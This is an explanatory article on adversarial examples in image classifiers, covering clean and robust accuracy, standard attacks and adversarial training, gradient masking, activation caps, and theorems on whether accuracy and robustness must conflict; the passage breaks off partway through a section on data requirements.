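# Clean accuracy, adversarial robustness and activation caps in image classifiers

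## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and activation caps

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear activation function. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels a large collection of example pictures correctly. A trained network can be very accurate and still mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a leading network of the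 time, gave it a different label.

Adversarial training, the standard defense against adversarial examples, usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Another proposal, which takes less compute, is to change the activation function, for instance by capping each neuron's output.

### Two accuracies and a budget

Clean accuracy, also called standard or natural accuracy, is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each image within a stated limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε. The attacker may also leave an image unchanged, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

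The budget depends on how one measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of ℓ∞ 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that fixes the usual budgets at ℓ∞ 8/255 or ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 or 100 classes), and ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The two CIFAR budgets are far from equivalent. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over all 3,072 values moves each by only 2.3 steps, compared with up to 8 under the ℓ∞ budget.

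Researchers chose these limits so that the picture's true label should stay the same. Croce and colleagues consider resistance to such small changes necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier, since the limits don't cover rotations, colour shifts and many other changes.

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network, since the problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images on which it fails. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack may succeed on more images. A robust accuracy of 50% means that one particular attack failed on half of the test images, so the figure is of little use without the name of the attack.

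### A worked example

A simple classifier might multiply three pixel values by the weights 1, −1 and 0.5, add the results, and answer "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. For the image (0.3, 0.2, 0.2), the total is 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the answer is "cat".

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.1 lowers the score most by subtracting 0.1 from every value with a positive weight and adding 0.1 to every value with a negative one. The image becomes (0.2, 0.3, 0.1) and the score becomes 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.05 = −0.05, which changes the answer to "dog". The score drops by 0.25, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.1 × (1 + 1 + 0.5). This calculation is exact for a linear classifier, and an image withstands the attack only if its score is further from zero than that product. Here, any budget below 0.08 would have left the decision unchanged.

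The 0.1 change in the three-pixel example is visible, but much smaller changes can suffice in real images because they have many more inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the total change an attacker can make to the score grows with the number of inputs, even when the change to each input stays fixed. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the score can move by about 96 times the average absolute weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and typically moves the score by about 1.7 times that weight if the weights are all of similar magnitude. A linear classifier of this kind, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on attacked ones, at the large budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

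### Attacks and adversarial training

A deep network is not linear, but over short distances it is close to it, and the gradient plays the part of the weights. The gradient here is the list of numbers that says how much the loss (a score that is high when the network is wrong) would rise if each pixel value went up a little. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

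x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. For a linear classifier, FGSM is the best possible attack, as in the example above. For a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

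Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each training image, the inner part finds the allowed change δ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer part chooses the weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights on the altered images instead of the originals. Standard training is the same procedure without δ.

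Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 with standard and with adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 95.2% after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training at ℓ∞ 8/255, but the adversarially trained network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Network size also mattered, as small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image.

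Training against FGSM instead of PGD takes much less compute, but it can produce high accuracy on FGSM images without robustness. In Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), an ImageNet network trained on FGSM images scored 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on FGSM images at ε = 8. Because the attack raised accuracy, it was not a valid test of robustness. They attribute this to what they call label leaking, in which FGSM uses the true label to make a simple, predictable change and the network learns to infer the label from that change. The effect disappeared when they used multi-step attacks.

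### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

FGSM and PGD use a network's gradients to find adversarial images. If the gradients don't help with this search, a problem called gradient masking, the attacks fail and the network looks robust even though adversarial images exist close to the originals.

Gradient masking can arise unintentionally. If a network is so confident that the probability it gives the correct class rounds to 1 in floating-point arithmetic, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 network in this state. Its clean accuracy was 81.3%, and a strong version of PGD reduced it only to 79.7%. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, was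 enough to make PGD work. Under their full set of attacks, the network's accuracy was 40.2%.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists warning signs of masked gradients. The usual one is that a many-step attack succeeds less often than a one-step attack. More steps should never hurt an attacker who has a good gradient, so accuracy should fall from FGSM to short PGD to long PGD, as it does in Mądry and colleagues' figures. Other signs are that attacks without access to the network's internals beat attacks with access, that random search finds adversarial images where gradient search finds none, that a larger perturbation budget does not help the attacker, and that an unlimited budget still leaves some images correctly classified. Of nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference, seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues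 broke six of those completely and one partly. They found no masked gradients in Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training.

A defense that shows none of these signs may still mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. Athalye and colleagues had themselves said that it does not cover every case of masking.

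The common safeguard is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to work without tuning for each defence. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, and one of these uses a loss that does not vanish when the network is overconfident. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Across 49 published networks, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and by more than 10 percentage points in 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%. On that network, the smallest-change attack flipped no correct answers, while Square Attack alone lowered accuracy to 20.4%.

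Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. Six years later, it is still the usual test of adversarial robustness, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable evaluation. An adaptive attack, which a researcher designs for one particular defence, can still reduce accuracy further than AutoAttack does.

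### Activation functions and the idea of a cap

The most common activation in image networks is the rectified linear unit, ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A negative input gives zero, and a positive input passes through unchanged, however large it is. Capped ReLU (also bounded or clipped ReLU) adds a ceiling t:

capped ReLU(z) = max(0, min(z, t))

With t = 1, an input of 0.4 gives 0.4, and inputs of 1.5 and 20 both give 1. A popular version with t = 6 is called relu6.

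Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the cap as a defence. They reasoned that each layer may magnify the changes it receives from the layer below, so a small change in the image can grow as it passes through the network. If every layer doubles the change, it is about a thousand times larger after ten layers. Unlike ReLU, a cap limits this growth, at least for neurons that reach it. They supported the idea with a bound on how far a capped network's output can move. Setting t too low blocks the signal that the network needs to classify images, while a very high t leaves an ordinary ReLU network.

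Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. They noted that designers choose functions like ReLU because near-linear networks are easy to train. Functions that level off are less linear, and in 2016 Kurakin and colleagues tried two of them, relu6 and tanh. They concluded that such functions might serve as an extra defence against many-step attacks.

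A capped ReLU is flat above its cap t, so a neuron that has reached t passes no gradient back to the image. If enough neurons are at the cap, PGD stalls, and the network scores well against it even if it is no harder to fool. For this reason, RobustBench excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero. In 2020, Croce and colleagues knew of no defence that achieved competitive robustness through zero gradients alone.

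Papers often combine caps with other changes to the activation function. A bounded activation keeps its output within a fixed range. A smooth activation has no kinks (points where its slope jumps). A learnable activation has a shape that training adjusts along with the weights. An activation can have any combination of these properties.

| Activation | Formula | Bounded | Smooth | Learnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
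| ReLU | max(0, z) | no | no | no |
| Capped ReLU | max(0, min(z, t)) | yes | no | only if training sets t |
| tanh | tanh(z) | yes | yes | no |
| PReLU | z if z ≥ 0, otherwise a·z | no | no | yes, through a |
| Softplus | ln(1 + eᶻ) | no | yes | no |
| GELU | z·Φ(z), where Φ is the normal distribution function | no | yes | no |
| Swish | z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | no | yes | no |

The distinction matters when a paper credits an activation with better robustness. For example, *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) varies how sharply a family of smooth functions bends near zero. None of those functions has a ceiling, so the results concern curvature and don't show the effect of a cap. *RCR-AF* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a function of the same name, a softplus with a limit on its input. It therefore has a ceiling as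 well as a smooth bend, and its two settings are fixed by hand, not learned.

### What a cap costs and what it buys

Whether an activation cap preserves clean accuracy is a separate question from whether it makes a network harder to fool. A cap so high that no neuron reaches it leaves clean accuracy unchanged and adds no robustness. A cap of zero makes every neuron output zero, so the network gives every image the same answer. An attacker cannot change that answer, but on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, clean and robust accuracy would both be 10%. Any useful cap lies between these extremes, and finding it requires measuring both clean and robust accuracy.

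Clean accuracy also depends on how the network was trained. Yu, Wang and colleagues measured the clean accuracy of RCR-AF after standard training and its robustness after adversarial training. Both measurements are valid, but they come from different networks, so they do not show that any single network improves on both. For Mądry and colleagues' architecture, the natural baselines for a capped network are 95.2% clean accuracy after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. A capped network with 90% clean accuracy would be 5.2 points below the first baseline and 2.7 points above the second.

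Comparing adversarially trained networks with each other can hide how much clean accuracy they lost. Bunzel (2026) writes in *VanillaBench* that robustness papers almost never report what the same architecture achieves after standard training, so a reader who sees 84% clean accuracy cannot tell whether robust training lowered it by two points or ten. Bunzel compares the clean accuracy of robust networks with that of standard-trained networks of the same architecture and finds an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and budget. A cap avoids that loss only if the same capped network stays near the standard-trained figure on clean images and also remains accurate under AutoAttack.

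## Proofs that accuracy and robustness can conflict

Robust networks' loss of clean accuracy might come from flaws in current training methods, or the data might make some loss unavoidable. Experiments cannot fully separate these explanations, because someone may later train a better network. A proof can separate them, but only for data with an exactly specified distribution.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

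The best-known proof comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They invented a classification problem with two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example consists of d + 1 numbers, called features, which play the part of pixels:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} ~ N(ηy, 1), independently

N(ηy, 1) is the normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. The strong feature x₁ matches the label with probability p, say 95%. Each weak feature is almost pure noise. With η = 0.03, its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

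Together, though, the weak features are very informative. The average of d = 10,000 of them has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when noise shifts it by more than three standard deviations in the direction opposite to y. A classifier that returns the sign of the average has a clean accuracy of 99.87%, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, which gives it exactly the other label's distribution. The averaging classifier's accuracy drops to 0.13%. The strong feature x₁ is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

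A cleverer classifier might combine the advantages of both, but Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε ≥ 2η is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the upper bound on robust accuracy is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature attains.

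The proof considers only the attacker who shifts every weak feature by 2η towards the wrong label, and it describes any classifier, however complicated, by two rates. Let B be the rate at which it sides with the strong feature when the strong and weak features point to different labels. Let A be the rate at which it contradicts both when they point to the same label. On clean data the weak features always come from the correct distribution. The strong feature agrees with them with probability p, and the classifier then errs at rate A. Otherwise the strong feature is wrong, and the classifier errs whenever it sides with it:

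clean error = pA + (1 − p)B

After the attack, the weak features always come from the wrong distribution. The classifier is now right if it sides with a correct strong feature, or if it contradicts everything when the strong feature is wrong too:

robust accuracy = pB + (1 − p)A

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives pB + p²A/(1 − p). Because p is at least one half, this is at least as large as the robust accuracy, which proves the theorem. When the strong and weak features indicate different labels, predicting the strong feature's label is nearly always wrong on clean data and nearly always right under attack, and a classifier cannot distinguish the two cases.

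The table applies these formulas to four classifiers, with p = 0.95, η = 0.03 and d = 10,000.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the ε = 0.06 shift | Theorem's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Strong feature on a random fifth of inputs, average on the rest | 98.9% | 19.1% | 21% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 2.6% |
| Most accurate possible on clean data | 99.95% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

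With an attack budget of ε = 0.01, the averaging classifier is still 97.7% accurate under attack and beats the strong feature on both clean and robust accuracy. It keeps that advantage up to ε of about 0.013, but at ε = 0.03 its accuracy under attack is no better than chance.

Tsipras and colleagues also worked out which classifier training would find. They studied a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to keep examples well away from its decision boundary. If the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 0.04 when d is 10,000), standard training produces more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training reaches p on both measures. It gives the weak features no weight because each unit of weight on one adds only η to the correct score on average but lets the attacker subtract ε.

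As a check on real data, they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier put weight even on pixels that barely correlate with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the best-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. This matches the constructed problem, although the task is easy and the model is linear.

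Ilyas and others later extended the idea to deep networks. Their explanation, as summarised in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026), is that images contain features that predict the label but that small perturbations disturb. A network that stops using these features to become robust loses the accuracy they provided. This is a hypothesis about photographs that the theorem does not prove.

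### Gaussian classes

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) finds the best possible robust classifier for a more standard problem. The two classes are Gaussians with variance 1 in every direction, centred at μ and −μ. The class at μ makes up a share π of the data. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget ε smaller than ‖μ‖, the distance from either centre to the midpoint.

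The best classifier for clean data and the best one under attack are both linear. Each measures how far along the line through the two centres an input lies, and chooses the class at μ if that position s is above a threshold:

clean: s > q / (2‖μ‖)

robust: s > q / (2(‖μ‖ − ε))

Here q = ln((1 − π)/π), which is zero when the classes are equally common and grows as the class at μ becomes rarer. The formulas differ because the attacker can move each class a distance ε towards the other, which leaves an ordinary classification problem with closer centres. Among regions with the same probability under a Gaussian, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands by ε, so curved boundaries don't help.

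When the classes are equally common, both thresholds are zero, so the same classifier is best on clean data and under attack. Accuracy and robustness therefore do not conflict, even though the attack lowers accuracy from 84.1% to 69.1% for ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5.

Dobriban and colleagues plot the case where the class at μ makes up only 20% of the data. The threshold is then 0.69 for the best clean classifier and 1.39 for the best robust one. The formulas give 88.8% clean and 79.2% robust accuracy for the first, and 86.3% and 81.4% for the second. Choosing the robust classifier therefore lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raises robust accuracy by 2.2. The thresholds differ by qε/(2‖μ‖(‖μ‖ − ε)), so the tradeoff depends on the class imbalance and the budget relative to ‖μ‖, and no amount of data or computing power removes it.

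CIFAR-10's classes are equally common, so this kind of imbalance could not explain a loss there. An ℓ∞ attacker, however, can cause a conflict even between balanced classes, as in Tsipras and colleagues' example but without their two-valued feature. Dobriban and colleagues show that the best linear classifier against such an attacker shrinks every coordinate of μ by ε and ignores the coordinates that are no larger than ε. Suppose μ has one coordinate of 1 and a hundred coordinates of 0.1, and ε = 0.1. The best clean classifier uses all of them and scores 92.1% on clean data and 73.8% under attack. The best robust classifier uses only the large coordinate and scores 84.1% on clean data and 81.6% under attack.

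When three Gaussian classes lie in a row, a classifier assigns the middle class a slab between two thresholds. If the slab is narrower than 2ε, an attacker can push any point out of it, so a robust classifier should either widen the slab or never predict the middle class. In one example with class shares of 35%, 30% and 35%, never predicting the middle class gives better robustness than the classifier with the highest clean accuracy has, even though doing so limits clean accuracy to 70%. A slight change in the class shares can abruptly switch the best robust classifier from one solution to the other.

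A theorem in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) extends the result to a simplified transformer that infers how to classify from labelled examples in its input. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training leaves the model's clean error strictly above the lowest possible error. This is because, much as in the ℓ∞ example, the direction that best separates the classes under attack differs from the one that does so on clean data. The theorem gives no general figure for the size of the gap, which may depend on the dimension, the budget and the shape of the classes.

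### Linear regression

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, studied the prediction of a number instead of a label. They assume inputs x with independent standard Gaussian entries, and a target y that equals ⟨x, θ₀⟩ plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The predictor is linear with coefficients θ, the loss is the squared error, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget ε. The attacker's best move is to shift x along θ, which adds ε‖θ‖ to the size of every error. On average this gives:

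clean error = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²

attacked error = clean error + ε²‖θ‖² + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖ · √(clean error)

The true coefficients θ₀ minimize the clean error. An attack changes the prediction less when the coefficients are smaller, so every optimal trade-off between clean and attacked error is a scaled-down copy of θ₀. The attack budget ε and the size of θ₀ relative to the noise determine how much to shrink. With ‖θ₀‖ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the true coefficients have a clean error of 1.00 and an attacked error of 2.05. Shrinking them by about 48% lowers the attacked error to its minimum of 1.76 but raises the clean error to 1.23.

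The formula also implies that, for ε up to √(2/π), about 0.8, the conflict requires noise. If σ is zero, the true coefficients minimize both errors in this range. With any noise, shrinking the coefficients somewhat lowers the adversarial error for every ε above zero.

These figures describe the best possible predictor. Javanmard and colleagues also calculated what adversarial training achieves when it learns d coefficients from n examples. If n is smaller than d, training against a weak attacker lowers the clean error, because it shrinks the coefficients and so reduces overfitting. The benefit fades as n/d grows. At a ratio of 10, the clean error stays nearly flat while the training attacker is weak, then rises quickly as the attacker gets stronger. With unlimited data, adversarial training reaches the optimal trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in neural networks,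 where adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits, and reduced it on the full datasets.

Robustness can also need more data without conflicting with accuracy in the long run. *Robust Alignment* (2026) restates a theorem by Schmidt and others that, for Gaussian classes, robust learning needs more examples than standard learning by a factor of about √d/log d, where d is the number of input dimensions. It adds that on the order of √d unlabelled examples can close this gap. In the regression problem, by contrast, the conflict remains even with more data.

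### Images with uncertain labels

Some pictures have no certain label. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) gives the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but may show the back of a dog. If 90% of pictures identical to it show cats and 10% show dogs, the best answer is "cat", which is wrong 10% of the time. The average of this unavoidable error over all pictures is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can have.

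Zhang and Sun argue that robustness raises the Bayes error. Robust training aims to make a classifier give an image's label to every input within the perturbation budget around that image. They model this by spreading each image's label evenly over its neighbourhood, which blurs the distribution. They prove that this blurring never lowers the Bayes error and raises it wherever neighbourhoods from different classes overlap.

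The blurred distribution only approximates what a robust classifier must handle, though, because an attacker chooses the worst point in the neighbourhood, not an average one. Dobriban and colleagues' exact solution shows how much the best thresholds for the two cases can differ. In one dimension, with a 20% minority class and ε = 0.5, the best threshold is 0.69 on clean data, about 0.75 for the blurred distribution and 1.39 under attack.

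In a separate theorem that does not use blurring, Zhang and Sun show that the unavoidable robust error is at least the share of images whose label is uncertain to any degree, which can be far larger than the Bayes error. If 30% of images each had a 10% chance of carrying a different label, the Bayes error would be 3% and the robust error at least 30%. The bound is this high because they count a classifier as robust at an image only if it is correct for every label that could occur there. The usual measure compares predictions with the one label in the test set, so a prediction of "cat" for an image that is 90% likely to be labeled a cat would count as correct nine times out of ten. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that accuracy measured in the usual way can exceed the limit this theorem implies, and they derive a different limit for it.

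Zhang and Sun also estimated that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images for which a mathematical check guarantees that no allowed change alters a correct answer. The best method reached 53.89% in 2017 and 62.84% in 2023. The ceiling is an estimate rather than a proved limit because calculating it requires the probability distribution of CIFAR images, which nobody knows. Zhang and Sun approximated that distribution by placing a smooth bump of probability around each sample, a method that is unreliable for images with 3,072 values each. The ceiling also applies only to robust accuracy, so it doesn't show how much clean accuracy a robust network must lose.

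*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers a weaker goal, in which a classifier may fail on a small part of each neighbourhood. Label uncertainty still limits accuracy, but the limit depends on a much smaller region around each image.

### How far the best boundary moves

Other theorems hold only for certain kinds of classifier. Nakkiran constructed a problem in which any linear classifier with almost no clean error must misclassify almost every attacked input, and suggested that the cause was the simplicity of linear classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues' cap of δp/(1 − p) holds for every classifier. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes their result as one about linear classifiers, but that is true only of their theorem on support vector machines.

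Morris and colleagues allow any classifier and study how far the boundary between two classes moves when it must withstand attack. They prove that the best robust boundary stays within a constant times √ε of the best clean boundary if that boundary may have corners, and within a constant times ε if it is smooth. The Gaussian thresholds fit this result, since the distance between them is roughly proportional to ε when ε is small. Accuracy and robustness can therefore conflict only slightly at small attack budgets.

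This guarantee is hard to apply to images. It concerns where the boundary lies, not how many images end up on the wrong side. It also requires each class to have a continuous probability density, which rules out Tsipras and colleagues' problem, where x₁ takes only two values. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions. For training on a finite sample, the proof needs up to about 1/ε³ᵈ examples in d dimensions, a number with more than 13,000 digits for CIFAR images at ε = 8/255.

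### From constructed data to photographs

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution for which the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent and not a product of poor training. Bunzel cites this result without limiting it to that distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is more careful and says only that such distributions exist. The paper that introduced TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, constructs another one.

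Extending the theorem to photographs would require showing that the features an attacker cannot disturb leave some labels undecided, as x₁ does when p is below 1. If p were 1, x₁ alone would classify both clean and attacked data perfectly, and the cap would disappear. People seem to be a counterexample for photographs, since they recognise objects despite tiny changes to the pixels. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect and robust classifier exists, current networks may rely on fragile features and lose accuracy when robust training takes these away. That may well be true, but it would be a limit of the networks and their training, whereas the theorem concerns limits that the data impose.

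These proofs show that accuracy and robustness must conflict for some data distributions. None of them uses a measured property of photographs, so they leave open whether natural images have such a distribution. That depends partly on whether the distance between images of different classes, which researchers can measure, is large compared with the largest change an attacker is allowed to make.

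## Proofs that the conflict is not inevitable

A robust classifier must label every allowed alteration of a cat photograph as a cat and every allowed alteration of a dog photograph as a dog. This is possible if no picture is an allowed alteration of both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a classifier can have both perfect accuracy and robustness when the gap between classes is wide enough, and they measured that gap in four image datasets.

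### Classes that lie far apart

Yang and colleagues call a set of labelled images r-separated if any two images with different labels are at least 2r apart. On such data, their classifier gives an input the label of the image closest to it.

Suppose an attacker moves a cat image x by less than r, to x′. The distance from x′ to the cat class is then less than r, because x is itself a cat. Let z be any image from another class. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from x to z is no longer than the route through x′:

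dist(x, z) ≤ dist(x, x′) + dist(x′, z)

The left side is at least 2r and the first term on the right is less than r, so x′ is more than r away from z. The cat class is still the nearest, so the answer is still "cat". The argument works for any number of classes and any distance measure, including ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances that Yang and colleagues found between training images of different classes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The theorem covers budgets below half the distance.

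| Dataset | Smallest distance | Half of it | Budget | Half-distance ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 18 |

Any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 54/255 in some pixel value, while an attacker may change each value by at most 8/255. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class is slightly larger. The attack budget for Restricted ImageNet is unusually small, but the distance between its classes would also exceed the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255. Before measuring distances, Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training images, including two copies of one picture with different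 labels, and a handful from Restricted ImageNet.

Yang and colleagues then checked whether a neural network can represent such a classifier by training a wide network of a common type with access to the CIFAR-10 test images. It reached 100% clean accuracy on those images and 99.99% under attack. Their usual attack was 10-step PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack. They concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic and comes from current training methods.

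### What the distances leave out

The theorem requires a gap between images of different classes, across all images that could occur, but the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that close pairs from different classes must at least be rare, since none appear in the test sets.

That reply is weakened by the fact that data can lack close pairs and still force a conflict. Suppose someone draws 50,000 examples from Tsipras and colleagues' constructed problem, which has 10,000 weak features. Any two examples will differ a lot in some of these noisy features, so ℓ∞ distances are large. By a rough calculation, the closest pair with opposite labels would be about 4.4 apart. Half of that is 36 times the budget of 0.06, a wider margin than in any of the four image datasets, yet no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new examples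 from this problem. Yang and colleagues correctly point out that the problem's full distribution is not separated, since Gaussian noise can put an example of either class anywhere, but a sample would not show this. The distances in CIFAR-10 rule out one cause of conflict, near-identical images with different labels, but they don't establish that photographs in general are separated.

Even if the classes are well separated, a learner may be unable to find the robust classifier. Applying the nearest-class rule requires knowing every possible member of each class. If the learner has only a training set, a new cat photograph may be far from every dog in it and even farther from every cat, so the rule would label it a dog.

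In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed an extreme case in which each example has d − 1 large features, each +1 or −1 at random. A rule φ assigns a label to every combination of these features, and one more feature equals the label times a tiny number δ. With 50,000 training examples, they use 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations.

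- A robust classifier exists. It rounds the large features to +1 or −1, which undoes any change smaller than 1, and then applies φ.
- An accurate classifier is easy to learn, since the sign of the tiny feature is always the label.
- A robust classifier is nearly impossible to learn. An attacker with budget δ sets the tiny feature to zero, so the learner must know φ. It has seen at most 1.2% of the combinations, and because φ could be any rule at all, those say nothing about the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, robust accuracy cannot exceed 50.6%.

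The classes in this construction are at least 2 apart, so Yang and colleagues' theorem holds, but it doesn't help the learner. Prach and Lampert also proved that if an ℓ∞-robust classifier exists, a learner can always find one with enough data, but the amount grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-sized images and a margin of 0.106, their bound is 37 × 10³⁰⁷² examples. Photographs must be far easier than this worst case, since networks learn some robustness from 50,000 of them. But photographs share one feature of the construction. Prach and Lampert found directions in CIFAR-10 images that contain only a tiny part of the variation between images. This is too little for a robust classifier to use, but a network can still classify from these directions with high clean accuracy.

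Network size may be another obstacle. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a ReLU network can classify N separated training examples robustly with a number of weights roughly proportional to N times the input dimension. They also proved that low robust error on new examples can require a network exponentially large in the input dimension, even when a linear classifier separates the classes. This weakens the evidence from Yang and colleagues' test-set network, because robustly fitting a fixed set of images can take far fewer weights than generalizing robustly. The exponential requirement is again a worst case. If images vary in only a few underlying ways, the requirement is smaller but still exponential in the number of those ways.

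*The Price of Robustness* (2026) similarly shows that a classifier whose training error is lower than the best possible error rate on new data can have stable predictions only if it comes from a large enough family of models. The proof assumes some unavoidable error, for example from mislabelled images, which perfectly separated data would not have.

### How many examples robustness takes

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed that robust generalization needs more data even with two Gaussian classes. Suppose there are 10,000 features, with mean +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and noise of standard deviation 5 in each. The ideal classifier returns the sign of the features' sum. It is practically perfect both on clean data and against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.5.

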